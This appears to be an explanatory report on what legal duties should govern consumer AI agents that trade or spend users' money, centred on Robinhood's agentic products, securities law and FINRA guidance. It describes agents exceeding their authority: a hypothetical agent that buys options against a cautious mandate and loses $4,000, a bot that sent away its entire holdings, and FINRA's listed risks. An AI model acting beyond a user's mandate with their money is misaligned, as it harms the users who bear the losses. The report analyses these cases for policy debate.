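# What duties should apply to consumer AI agents that trade or spend users' money?

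## Consumer agents with access to money, and the duties in question

A consumer agent is an AI system that uses a private person's money on that person's instructions, for example to place orders for shares or pay merchants. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about investing, it can place trades. A legal agent is a person or firm that acts for another under the law of agency. Software has no legal personality, so a consumer agent is not a legal agent and cannot owe duties itself, which means any duties must fall on a person or company.

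Hobbyists have connected their own trading programs to brokerage accounts for years. In 2026 brokers began to offer this connection to ordinary customers. The main case is Robinhood, a US broker known for its commission-free trading app. It had 28.7 million funded customers at the end of September (Pawar, 2026, *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings*). On 27 May 2026 it launched Agentic Trading, which lets a customer's AI agent trade shares, and the Agentic Credit Card, which lets the agent make purchases (Robinhood, 2026). On 29 September it announced Robinhood Agents, a version inside its own app for people who have never set up an AI tool (Robinhood, 2026).

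Financial advisers, brokers and trading firms that do comparable work have legal duties to their clients or to the market. People disagree about whether those duties apply to consumer agents, and whether they should. The comparison site Finder notes that in June 2026 a group of House Democrats, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to ask how the agency oversees agentic trading.

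### How an agent places a trade

To use the product that Robinhood launched in May, the user adds the address of Robinhood's trading server to the settings of an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. The assistant connects to the server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside services. An MCP server gives the assistant a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. One tool might fetch a share price and another might place an order. To use a tool, the model writes a request with the inputs filled in. The assistant's software sends the request to the server, which returns a result that the model uses in its next step. The model has no other route to the market, so every order it places goes through a tool that the broker built and could program to refuse the order.

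The user then opens and funds a dedicated account. Finder describes this as a separate self-directed individual account, meaning the customer makes the investment decisions and the broker only carries them out. It cannot be a retirement account, and the user must already hold an ordinary Robinhood account in good standing. The agent can trade only with the money in the dedicated account, but an outside agent can read the positions, balances, account numbers and order history of all the user's Robinhood accounts.

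The user then gives the agent an instruction in plain language. Together with any limits in the settings, this forms the agent's mandate, meaning what the user has authorised it to do. Mandates vary widely in how much they leave open. "Buy $200 of Ford stock", an example from Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. In its launch announcement, Robinhood suggests a much broader use, in which an investor who believes in AI or semiconductor companies has an agent build a portfolio, watch for new entrants and analyst upgrades, and regularly shift money toward the strongest opportunities. That instruction specifies no shares or amounts. If the agent may also act without asking first, it has discretion, and most of the legal argument is about agents of this kind.

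To carry out the user's instruction, the agent looks up prices and holdings, chooses an order and calls the order tool. A Robinhood company registered as a broker takes the order and sends it for execution, and a sister company clears it. The user may not see the order beforehand. Finder reports that Robinhood is still rolling out trade approvals for outside agents. A user without this feature can tell the agent to show each order first, but that works only as long as the model follows that instruction.

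The user gets a push notification after the trade, in time to stop the next trade but not that one. The app also shows a live feed of the agent's activity, with its profits and losses, and lets the user disconnect the agent with one tap.

The credit card works similarly. The user connects an agent to a second MCP server, run by Robinhood's banking arm, and gives it a virtual card with its own number and a spending limit that only the user can change. The agent cannot see the user's main card number. Approval of each purchase is optional. In one of Robinhood's examples, a small business owner tells the agent to buy the ingredients for a custom cake without spending more than $50. It is easy to check that the total is within the limit, but harder to check whether the agent bought the right ingredients.

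### The in-app agents, their use and their rivals

Robinhood Agents doesn't require an outside assistant. In the Robinhood app, customers name the agent, open the dedicated account, pick a model and type instructions. In a demonstration that Roberts watched, the available models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Customers can also cap how much the agent trades at a time.

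In this version, the customer must approve each trade by default but can change the setting at any time. With approvals off, the agent acts alone, and the customer still bears the loss from a bad trade, as PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) pointed out two days after the announcement. Robinhood has also announced Loops, a feature that turns an instruction into a standing order to research and trade on a schedule or around the clock. Robinhood's product page still lists Loops as coming soon. Loops would fit poorly with approvals, because a strategy that runs overnight cannot wait for a sleeping customer to approve each trade.

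Agentic Trading began with shares only. According to Finder, agents can now also place orders for options and cryptocurrency, though they cannot combine several options in one order, or transfer or lend crypto. A buyer of options can lose the whole purchase price within days.

Usage figures differ by date and by what they count. Robinhood's September release reports over 150,000 customers with agentic accounts and almost 30 million uses of its tools by agents each day. A tool use can be as small as looking up a price, so the number of trades must be far lower, although Roberts describes these uses as transactions. Finder gives later figures, which it attributes to Robinhood, of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in notional trading volume, the face value of everything traded. Most recently, on the third-quarter earnings call of 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors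 that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts and that the in-app features were still at an early stage. A Chinese translation of the call appears in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

The $250 million in agentic accounts is less than a tenth of one per cent of the $396 billion that Pawar gives for all assets on the platform, and averages about $1,250 for each of the 200,000 customers. Most customers seem to be trying the product with modest sums. Robinhood's separate automated investing service, which manages portfolios for a small percentage fee, had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets by late April, according to The Information, or roughly $5,600 a customer. The agentic accounts are active. Their trading volume since May, coincidentally also $1.6 billion, is more than six times the money now in them, although this ratio is crude because an option's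 notional value can be far larger than the price the buyer paid for it.

Some of this activity is ordinary portfolio upkeep. In Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), Robinhood's product head Abhishek Fatehpuria mentions people rebalancing their holdings and others "setting up hypotheses".

Rival firms offer similar products. Webull lets all its US clients connect their own agents and supports futures and event contracts, which Robinhood's agents cannot yet trade. Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the firms that accept outside agents through MCP. Finder instead groups Public with SoFi as companies that keep the AI inside their own apps. SoFi's tool, Composer, executes strategies the customer has already reviewed, so it has much less discretion than an agent with an open-ended mandate.

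### The parties and three arrangements

A consumer agent's trade or purchase involves several parties. The user owns the money and writes the mandate. The developer trained the model that the agent runs on. The deployer turns the model into an agent and offers it to users. For trades, a broker, which is a regulated firm, holds the investment account and sends its orders to market. For purchases, a card issuer takes the broker's place, and a merchant receives the payment. Providing the card can itself involve several firms. For example, Robinhood Credit offers Robinhood's card, and Coastal Community Bank issues it under licence from Visa.

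One company can fill more than one of these roles, and which company fills which role depends on how the user gets the agent.

| Arrangement | Developer | Deployer | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software the user runs alone | Whoever published the model | The user | Receives orders and may not know that software chose them |
| General assistant connected by MCP | An AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic | The company that offers the assistant, often the developer itself | Supplies the account and the order tools |
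| Broker's own in-app agent | An AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic | The broker | The same firm as the deployer |

Suppose a user downloads a free model, writes a short program around it and connects the program to a brokerage account. No company has offered that person an agent. The developer published a general-purpose model and may never learn how it is used, and the broker may be unable to tell the agent's orders from any others. If a regulated firm is to owe a duty for the agent's choices, it would have to be the broker, because no other regulated firm is involved.

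The company behind a general assistant has a continuing relationship with the user and controls the software that turns a request into an order. But it may not have built the assistant for investing, and it usually has no licence as a broker or adviser. The broker has the licence but doesn't control the model, so each firm can blame the other when something goes wrong.

That division largely disappears with the in-app agent. Robinhood selects the models on offer, supplies the tools and data, sets the defaults, holds the money and executes the trades. But it does not treat hosting an agent as giving advice, and it still refers to a "third-party AI agent" in its product page disclosures.

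The parties also earn money in different ways. Pawar reports that $867 million of Robinhood's $1.424 billion in third-quarter revenue came from transactions, including $399 million from options. An agent that makes more trades, and more options trades in particular, is therefore likely to benefit the broker whether or not it benefits the user. Developers earn fees for the computing that agents use. Robinhood is offering GPT-6 Luna free until the end of the year and charges standard rates for the other models. The firms that sell market data through the app charge $5 to $30 a month. These sources of revenue show where conflicts of interest could arise, but they do not prove that any agent acts against its user.

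### The duties that professionals owe today

Four kinds of duty recur in the debate. Three concern the quality or honesty of a professional's judgment about a client's money. The fourth is risk controls, which check orders regardless of how good the judgment behind them is.

Suitability is the duty to recommend only what fits the customer's finances, aims and tolerance for loss. In the United States it comes from Rule 2111 of FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers. A broker must understand the product, have grounds to think it fits the particular customer, and avoid an excessive series of trades, even if each trade would be acceptable alone. Since 2020, a stricter rule has replaced it for recommendations to US retail customers. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, firms that give personal investment advice or manage portfolios still owe their clients a duty of suitability.

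The stricter US rule is the SEC's Regulation Best Interest. A broker that recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest and may not put its own interests first. It must disclose the material facts about the recommendation, take reasonable care over it, and address its conflicts of interest. The duty applies only to recommendations, so a broker that merely executes a customer's own decisions in a self-directed account does not owe it. The self-directed label on Robinhood's agentic accounts therefore matters, but Robinhood acknowledges in its May disclosures that the product "operates differently from traditional self-directed investing" because the agent may place orders without the customer's direct input.

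Fiduciary duty is the duty of care and loyalty that someone entrusted with another person's affairs owes to that person. US investment advisers owe it under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and it covers the whole relationship, including monitoring a portfolio that the adviser has agreed to manage. The duty of loyalty forbids advisers from serving themselves or a third party at the client's expense. An adviser with a conflict of interest must remove it or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Robo-advisers, the regulated services that use a fixed algorithm to build and manage a portfolio from a client's answers to a questionnaire, also owe fiduciary duty when they register as investment advisers. Legal agents in general owe it to the people they act for.

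Risk controls are automatic limits on orders or payments, such as size caps, price checks and a kill switch that stops all activity at once. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to screen orders before sending them and block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like errors in price or size. The European Union puts similar obligations, including a kill switch, on investment firms that trade by algorithm. These rules are meant mainly to protect markets and the firms themselves, so a broker can comply fully while a customer loses everything on orders of normal size.

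### A $10,000 example

Using a single case makes the arguments easier to compare. A user puts $10,000 into a dedicated account and tells the agent to "grow this steadily, never lose more than 10%". The agent buys options and loses $4,000.

Suppose the options were calls, which each give their owner the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If the share price stays below that price, the option expires worthless and the buyer loses everything paid for it. On the natural reading of the instruction, the account should never have fallen below $9,000. It now holds $6,000 and would have to grow by two-thirds to get back to where it started.

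This could have happened without the agent ignoring the limit, because it was unclear what the ten per cent referred to. If the agent applied the figure to each trade, it could have spent $1,000 on options four times, kept within its own version of the rule each time, and lost the full $4,000. "Steadily" is no clearer, although few people would think it describes short-dated options.

Robinhood's controls would have given this user only limited protection. The dedicated account would have protected the user's other savings but still allowed a loss of $10,000, ten times what the user meant to risk. A limit of $1,000 per trade would have allowed all four orders. If each order had required approval, the user would have needed to know enough about options to refuse. The trading controls Robinhood describes in its two releases do not include a limit on total losses, the only limit this user asked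 for.

If a human adviser had managed the money under the same instruction, the adviser would have owed a fiduciary duty and would have found those trades very hard to defend. A broker's representative who recommended the options would have had to satisfy the best-interest duty. But a broker that only received the four orders would have checked whether the account held enough cash and whether the price and size looked like mistakes, and all four orders could have passed.

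Who should answer for the $4,000, and what should the law have required before the agent lost it? Five positions have taken shape:

- The user is responsible, having chosen the agent, written the mandate and decided how much money to put within its reach.
- Existing adviser and broker duties already apply, because a firm whose software picks investments for a particular person is giving advice or making recommendations, whatever it calls the product.
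- Developers and deployers should owe a new duty of loyalty, so that they cannot build an agent that favours them, or a third party that pays them, over its user.
- Brokers should impose risk controls on every agent's orders, since a hard limit works even if nobody can explain why the agent placed the order.
- Refund and liability rules should move the loss from the user to a firm when an agent spends outside its mandate, much as card rules already do for fraud.

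## The case that the user is responsible

On this view, the user bears the $4,000 loss, as any investor bears the loss on a bad trade. The brokers that offer agents take this position in their customer terms. Roberts reports that Robinhood compares acting on an agent's suggestions to asking the internet or a friend.

### The agent as the user's tool

Investors have long used software to carry out their decisions. A stop-loss order sells a share once its price falls to a level the customer picked, and nobody thinks the broker advised the sale. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page for customers, gives a sample instruction to buy $100 of a stock every time its price drops 2% or more in a day. A customer who types that has made the investment decision, and the agent only has to watch the price. A hobbyist could have written the same rule in a few lines of code years ago, and no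 broker would have owed them a duty of suitability.

Defenders of this view also hold users responsible under looser mandates, because delegating is itself a choice. Brokers took this approach before they offered agents. In a 2025 version of Robinhood's *Crypto Customer Agreement*, customers accept that they give any third party access to their accounts solely at their own risk. The user is also the only party who knows about the rent due next month, the savings held elsewhere and how much a $4,000 loss would hurt. And if firms had to reimburse an agent's losses, a user could order the riskiest strategy available, keep any gains and leave the firm with the losses.

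The dedicated account makes this responsibility easier to bear, because the user decides in advance how much the agent can lose. The limit holds even if the agent fails completely. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde, built by an OpenAI employee who gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Days later, last February, the bot tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it held, worth about $250,000 by its own account. The instruction did not prevent the error, but the loss was limited to what the bot held.

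That protection depends on the account holding only the customer's own cash. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which the company wrote for employees testing the in-app agent before its release, allows for margin accounts. Customers with these accounts trade partly with borrowed money and can lose more than they put in.

A broker also cannot easily vet software that it does not run. Robinhood's help page gives set-up steps for Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and Grok, among others, and an address for connecting any other platform that supports MCP. A developer can update a model overnight, and two people using the same model may give it different instructions and data. A broker that had to approve each agent would probably permit only a few from large companies and shut out users who write their own. When the product launched in May, Robinhood's Abhishek Fatehpuria described its intended customers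 as early adopters who bring their own tools, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). People like that can reasonably take responsibility for what they connect.

Still, a broker can examine an agent's orders even if it cannot examine the agent's reasoning. Robinhood promised in May that its support staff could review what a customer had asked an agent to do and what the agent then did. If they can, the broker can learn a good deal about what the customer authorized, at least after something has gone wrong.

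### The cost of advice for small accounts

Robinhood's average agentic account holds about $1,250. An adviser charging 1% a year would earn $12.50 from it, too little to pay a person to ask about the customer's finances and review the answers. If the law required that work for every agent, firms might set a high minimum balance or drop the product, and people with small savings would lose access first.

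Savers who cannot get an agent might still use AI to invest. Among the heaviest AI users, 37% already rely on it as their main tool for managing money, according to PYMNTS. Savers can ask a chatbot for share tips and place the orders themselves, without a dedicated account to limit their losses.

Robinhood's business is evidence against the strong form of this argument. Its automated investing service belongs to an SEC-registered investment adviser, so it owes fiduciary duty, and its accounts averaged only about $5,600 in April. The duty has not priced out customers with small accounts. But the firm can check beforehand how the service builds portfolios, whereas a firm responsible for an open-ended agent would have to answer for trades it could not predict. The extra cost is hard to estimate and is probably higher for an agent that may buy options than for one limited to broad index funds.

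### The terms users accept

In August 2026, Finder compared the published disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five platforms leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

Robinhood calls its agentic account "self-directed" on its help page and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours", including when an agent places the orders. Customers assume all risk for those orders, and Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Webull similarly makes users solely responsible for verifying order details before execution, according to the June announcement of its MCP server (TMCnet, 2026). This requirement is reasonable for someone who reviews each order, but it makes little sense for a user who has let the agent trade overnight.

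Public, a US investing app, runs its own agents and describes the process in its *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*. The user types instructions, and the software may ask follow-up questions before turning the instructions into one or more confirmation screens. Once the user has reviewed and confirmed these, the agent repeats the transactions, or makes them when the user's conditions are met, without asking again. The agreement makes the user solely responsible for whether the strategy is suitable, both at the start and as the user's circumstances change. Public also says that the software does not consider the user's goals or aversion to risk.

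The user must also check completed trades and act immediately to limit losses if one looks wrong. Public accepts no liability for damages related to "Content", which covers the user's instructions and the software's interpretation of them. On its face, this excludes liability for losses caused by the software misreading an instruction. For most other damages, Public limits its total liability to what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. The user also agrees to cover Public's costs if someone brings a claim over how the user used the service.

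These terms are severe, but the way the product works gives them some support. Public's customers see the planned transactions before they switch the agent on, so the arrangement is often close to an elaborate standing order. SoFi's disclaimer for Composer has a similar basis.

Robinhood's in-app agent can have far more discretion, yet it comes with the same disclaimers as outside agents. Its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, repeats the May disclosures almost word for word, including the "third-party" label. The in-app agent may have no separate public contract. In early November, Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* listed agreements for options, stock lending and the Cortex assistant, but none named for agents.

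Robinhood's public page treats the in-app agent as third-party software, which is hard to reconcile with the company's employee testing agreement. The agreement calls the agent "a first-party experience" that runs on another company's language model. Robinhood provides and operates the account connection, tools, skills and interface, and logs the tester's interactions. But the agreement attributes the agent's output to the model alone, says none of it is advice, and makes the tester solely responsible for suitability. The agreement does not bind ordinary customers, and Robinhood may have changed the wording before release.

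Robinhood's Cortex, an assistant that answers questions and prepares orders, shows how much the approval step matters. The *Cortex Assistant Disclosure* says that Robinhood owns the assistant but that it does not give advice or recommendations. Under the *Cortex Agreement*, the assistant fills in an order ticket but cannot complete the trade until the customer reviews it and taps a button. The customer therefore makes some decision about every order, even if a hasty one. A customer who turns off approvals for an agent no longer makes that decision, but the disclaimers still treat every trade as the customer's choice.

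### Regulatory support for waiting

Supporters of user responsibility also argue that rules written now would freeze a product that is still changing. A rule written in May, when Robinhood's agents could trade only shares, would already be partly out of date.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins has expressed sympathy for this kind of argument. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a 2026 speech given in a personal capacity, he described AI as the latest in a line of tools that includes the telegraph and the ticker tape. He rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime and warned against forcing new technology into existing categories. He added that the SEC would not dictate which models firms use.

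Atkins's main precedent was Regulation ATS, the SEC's framework for alternative trading systems. Electronic trading systems grew quickly in the 1990s and did not fit the rules for stock exchanges. For several years, SEC staff dealt with them through no-action letters, in which staff say they will not recommend enforcement if a firm operates as it has described. The SEC then let these systems be regulated as brokers instead of as full exchanges. Atkins's point was that the agency let the technology develop before it designed suitable rules.

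The precedent supports delaying new duties more than it supports excusing a broker from existing ones. The trading systems ended up under broker regulation, and Robinhood is already a registered broker. Atkins also insisted that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy." He did not say whether this covers agents offered to customers, and he may have meant AI that firms use in their own operations. If the principle covers customer products, it applies most naturally to an in-app agent, because the broker deploys it.

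A 13 April 2026 statement from the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets offers narrower support. It concerns interfaces that people use to prepare transactions in crypto asset securities, which are securities recorded on a blockchain. In the staff's view, a company can offer some of these interfaces without registering as a broker if it meets certain conditions. By analogy, a company that provides software for preparing a trade does not necessarily act as a broker in that trade.

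The analogy is limited because an agent with discretion can choose and send a transaction itself, rather than just prepare one for the user to approve. The statement concerns whether a company must register as a broker, so it could be more useful to a company offering an assistant than to Robinhood, which has already registered. It also gives the views of staff, which do not bind the Commission or the courts. Atkins suggested that the SEC might adopt formal rules to address the issues the statement raised.

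In their June letter to the SEC, *Request for Information re Agentic Trading*, Foster and Sherman (2026) asked when an agent or its developer would have to register, and whether agents or the people who control them would have to act in the user's best interest.

### Newsletters and trading signals

Two American court cases help to show how far the comparison with "the internet or a friend" can go.

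Christopher Lowe ran an investment advisory business until the SEC revoked its registration, following convictions that included misappropriating a client's money. He continued to publish investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because the Investment Advisers Act excludes genuine financial publications of general and regular circulation from its definition of an adviser. Lowe did not tailor his commentary to any subscriber's portfolio, and as long as his communications stayed impersonal, the Act did not require him to register.

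*Lowe* gives some support to a developer that sells a general-purpose model to millions of people. Public's statement that its software ignores individual circumstances also fits the reasoning in *Lowe*, although the software does respond to one person's instructions. Lowe's subscribers did not get personalised advice, so the comparison is harder to make for Robinhood's in-app agent, which can review the customer's own portfolio. In the version that employees tested, the agent also kept a memory drawn from the person's account, holdings and past conversations to personalise its behaviour.

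*CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) supports the opposite conclusion. The company AVCO sold customers a program, Recurrence, that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. AVCO marketed it as a system to follow without second-guessing. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, argued that AVCO should have registered as a commodity trading advisor. AVCO replied that its signals were speech, so the First Amendment protected them from the registration requirement.

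The federal appeals court in New York sided with the CFTC. Recurrence's signals were supposed to trigger trades directly, so they did not give customers ideas to think over. The court saw no relevant difference between a person carrying out such signals and a computer chip doing so.

When approvals are off, an agent can place an order without a person passing it along. Under the reasoning in *Vartuli*, its output therefore looks more like a trading mechanism than a publication. The decision is a limited precedent for agents that trade shares, since it interpreted commodities law and binds only the federal courts in that circuit. The brokers can also point out that AVCO supplied the trading rules, whereas a consumer agent starts from the user's own words.

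How much that difference matters depends on the mandate. A user who tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock after every 2% fall has supplied the rule. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". A user who gives that instruction chooses the theme but leaves the agent to choose the shares. In the $10,000 example, the user did not even choose a theme, so the decision to buy options came almost entirely from the software.

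### Where the disclaimers stop working

A contract cannot waive a duty that US securities law imposes. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act or its rules, including Regulation Best Interest. The Investment Advisers Act has a similar provision. If a broker has recommended the options, a clause making the user "solely responsible" for suitability does not release the broker from its best-interest duty. Public acknowledges such limits by applying its liability caps only as far as the law permits.

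The broker can answer that it owed no duty the customer could have waived, because it only executed the customer's decisions. The law does allow a firm to offer a narrow service and owe narrow duties, but the outcome depends on what the firm did, even if it called the account self-directed. A customer who challenges that label will usually have to do so in private arbitration. In *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987), the Supreme Court held that section 29(a) protects the substantive duties in the Act but does not stop a broker from requiring customers to arbitrate. Arbitrators seldom explain their awards at length, so even many such cases might not produce a clear rule.

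The case for holding the user responsible is weakest when the broker supplies the agent. Users find, configure and connect outside agents themselves. Robinhood, however, can test each combination of model and tools in its in-app agent before release, so it can no longer argue that it cannot vet software it does not run. The expected customer has also changed from the early adopter to anyone with the app. In Robinhood's September announcement, Fatehpuria told people they were "at a disadvantage if you're not using Robinhood." Robinhood was promoting its own product, and unlike most friends who suggest trades, it earns money from the trades its agent suggests.

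Standing instructions weaken the argument further. Employees testing the agent could set up automations that ran as often as every minute and placed one or more trades each time. A user might write one sentence in January and be responsible for the results of thousands of decisions by June. The testing agreement also warned that a person who trades this way may not see quotes or disclosures, whether or not the law requires Robinhood to show them, and disclaimed liability for that as far as the law allows. A tester's consent cannot excuse Robinhood from providing a disclosure the law requires.

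The user's choices still matter. A person who turns off approvals after a clear warning has accepted some risk, and one who asks for aggressive options trading has little reason to complain when the agent buys options. But the user in the example asked for steady growth and a limit on losses, so the brokers can only argue that the user is responsible for having trusted the agent at all.

### Who bears the $4,000

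If the user ran the software alone, the user bears the loss. The user was both the customer and the deployer, and the broker had no reason to single out the four orders. The case for user responsibility is strongest here, although even a self-directed account carries some protection. US brokers must approve a customer for options trading before accepting the first options order, so a broker that approved someone plainly unfit could face a complaint over the approval.

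If the user connected a general assistant through MCP, Robinhood's terms still hold the user responsible for the whole $4,000. The user might have a better argument against the company that deployed the assistant than against Robinhood, because the assistant picked the options, but that company would deny acting as an investment adviser.

The contract for a broker's in-app agent also puts the loss on the user, but here the user has the best chance of shifting it. If the user approved all four orders, the broker can point to four separate decisions. If approvals were off, the broker can point only to the mandate and the setting, and the user can answer that the broker's product chose the options even though the user had asked for steady growth. If an arbitrator agrees that this was a recommendation, the disclaimer of suitability cannot remove the broker's duty. Otherwise, the user may recover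 very little. Under Public's general cap, for example, a customer who had paid $10 a month for the service could claim at most $120.

Insurance does not cover this user's loss. When a US broker fails, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces missing cash and securities, up to $500,000 per customer. It does not cover a fall in an investment's value or a claim over bad advice, as Finder notes. The agent spent this user's money on options, so no cash or securities are missing from the account.

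## The case that existing adviser and broker duties already reach these agents

A human adviser who turned "grow this steadily" into four options trades would have owed the user a fiduciary duty. People who think existing duties already cover consumer agents argue that a company owes the same duty when its software makes the same choice. US law defines advisers and recommendations by what a firm does for its customer, and neither definition requires a human to do the work. Robo-advisers already owe a fiduciary duty on this basis.

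It is close to settled that existing duties apply to regulated firms that use AI in their own advisory work. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, says that the existing framework "squarely applies to agentic AI" and that firms have no "GenAI made me do it" defence. If a broker's representative passes on a share tip from ChatGPT, the tip must still be in the customer's best interest. The dispute is over whether these duties also apply to firms that connect or host an agent and say that the customer makes the decisions.

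### The Advisers Act test

The Investment Advisers Act defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities. In a 1987 release, SEC staff explained how they interpret each element of this definition. The release does not bind courts, but it still guides firms.

Any economic benefit counts as compensation, even without a separate fee for advice. So the monthly price of an AI assistant would probably qualify, as would the revenue a broker earns when an agent trades.

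A company is in the business of giving advice if it presents itself as an adviser, charges an identifiable fee for advice, or gives specific advice more than rarely, even if advice is not its main activity. So many Robinhood customers hold agentic accounts that some assistants must be choosing securities every day.

The advice must also concern securities. Shares and options on shares are securities, but many crypto assets are not, and neither are groceries such as cake ingredients. So even if this position is right about trading, these duties would not protect a cardholder whose agent buys the wrong thing.

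A company that meets the Advisers Act's definition of an investment adviser owes a fiduciary duty whether or not it registers. Exceptions to the definition include the one for publishers that protected Lowe's newsletters, and one for brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it.

Robinhood's in-app agent could fall outside the broker exception if a customer gives it too much discretion. In 2019 the SEC explained that a broker with unlimited discretion over an account goes beyond incidental advice. More limited discretion can still be incidental, such as choosing only when to place an order or buying a type of security within specific parameters set by the customer. An instruction to buy $100 of a named stock after every 2% fall easily fits this description. But an agent told to "grow this steadily" has close to unlimited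 discretion if it trades without approvals, because the instruction sets almost no parameters.

Robinhood can reply that the discretion belongs to the customer's agent, not the broker. Robinhood also charges for most of the models it offers, so a regulator would have to decide whether customers are paying for advice or only for computing.

Lawyers at Husch Blackwell write in *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026) that it is unsettled whether an autonomous system that trades for a retail user gives investment advice. If it does, they add, the adviser could be the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool to users. They think the SEC may answer these questions case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation.

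Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees advisers, acknowledged in February that AI tools raise unresolved questions about what counts as advice and who must register, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). By October, the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

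### What counts as a recommendation

Brokers owe the best-interest duty only when they make a recommendation, which Regulation Best Interest does not define. The SEC adopted FINRA's approach, which uses all the facts to determine whether a communication amounts to a call to action or would reasonably influence a customer to trade a particular security. The more closely a firm tailors a message to one customer, the more likely that message is to count as a recommendation.

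FINRA's predecessor applied this approach to websites in 2001. In one of its examples, a firm makes a recommendation when a customer enters a goal, age, financial condition and risk tolerance into its tool and the tool displays specific securities that would meet the goal. In another, a customer uses objective criteria to search a broad list of securities, which does not count as a recommendation by the firm. An agent that reads a customer's portfolio and picks an option to suit the customer's stated aim is much closer to the first tool.

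In 2023, state securities regulators proposed broadening the definition of a recommendation to include a broker's use of any method to feature or promote an account type or a specific security. Robinhood (2023) objected that this would "drive a gaping hole" through the exception for self-directed accounts. The objection is fair for a list of popular shares that every customer sees, but weaker when software selects one contract for one person's account.

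An agent with approvals switched off raises a different problem, because it buys without first suggesting the trade to anyone. The SEC dealt with a similar problem in *Paul C. Kettler*, a 1992 disciplinary decision, by treating trades that a representative made without the customer's specific authorisation as implicitly recommended. Otherwise a representative could have avoided the duty by not asking first. Robinhood would presumably say that *Kettler* concerned a broker's own staff and that its agent is not staff.

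### The best-interest duty applied to the options

If the agent's choice does count as the broker's recommendation, Regulation Best Interest imposes four obligations.

The disclosure obligation requires the broker to tell the customer the material facts about their relationship by the time it makes the recommendation. These include costs, conflicts of interest and any significant limits on what the broker recommends. Robinhood's warnings about AI errors would help meet this obligation, but telling customers that the product gives no recommendations would not.

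The care obligation has three parts, which follow those of FINRA's suitability rule. The reasonable-basis part requires a broker to understand a product's risks, rewards and costs, and to have reason to think the product could be right for at least some customers. Ordinary call options would pass, since some investors use them knowingly.

Under the customer-specific limb, a recommendation must suit the particular customer, given factors such as age, other investments, experience, need for cash and tolerance for loss. The four options trades would almost certainly fail this test, because the user had asked for steady growth and named a maximum loss, and the agent bought contracts that could expire worthless. Debevoise adds that a broker must be able to show how it weighed costs and reasonably available alternatives. That is difficult if the model cannot produce a reliable explanation of why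 it chose an option over an index fund, for example.

The quantitative limb covers excessive trading. FINRA looks at how often the account's money turns over and how much the account must earn to cover its costs. As a rough guide, regulators suspect excessive trading when annual turnover reaches six times the account's average value or costs exceed 20% of it. This limb has little bearing on the example, which involves only $4,000 of purchases. It would matter more for an automation that trades every few minutes. Even then, the cost measure might not detect excessive trading, because regulators developed it for brokers who traded to collect commissions, and Robinhood charges none on shares.

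The conflict of interest obligation requires brokers to have written policies for identifying conflicts and disclosing or eliminating them. Its stricter parts concern human staff. A broker must mitigate incentives for its representatives to put their own interests first, and must end certain sales contests and bonuses. An AI agent doesn't earn bonuses, so if a broker set up its agent in a way that favoured options, which bring in a large share of Robinhood's revenue, it might be able to deal with much of that conflict through disclosure.

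Finally, the compliance obligation requires a firm to have policies and procedures designed to achieve compliance with the whole rule. A firm that says it does not supervise or audit its agents would have trouble showing that it has such policies and procedures.

### FINRA's guidance on agents and auto-trading

FINRA says its rules are meant to be technologically neutral, so they apply to AI as they would to any other tool. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of the oversight report for 2026 that it published in December 2025, lists the risks it sees in agents:

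- They may act without human approval.
- They may go beyond the authority the user gave them or meant to give them.
- Their reasoning may involve so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome.
- They may store, disclose or misuse sensitive data.
- A general-purpose agent may lack the specialist knowledge that a task requires.
- A badly designed reward in training may lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets.
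- They also share the familiar problems of generative AI, including bias and invented facts.

Several of these fit the $10,000 example well. The agent acted without approval, exceeded the authority the user meant to give it, and may have had too little information about what a "steady" portfolio looks like.

However, FINRA wrote the list for firms that build or use agents, and asks them only to consider how to monitor and restrict what the agents do. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive vice president, says the types of agents that member firms were starting to explore included ones that devise strategies and execute trades. He also says the post creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones.

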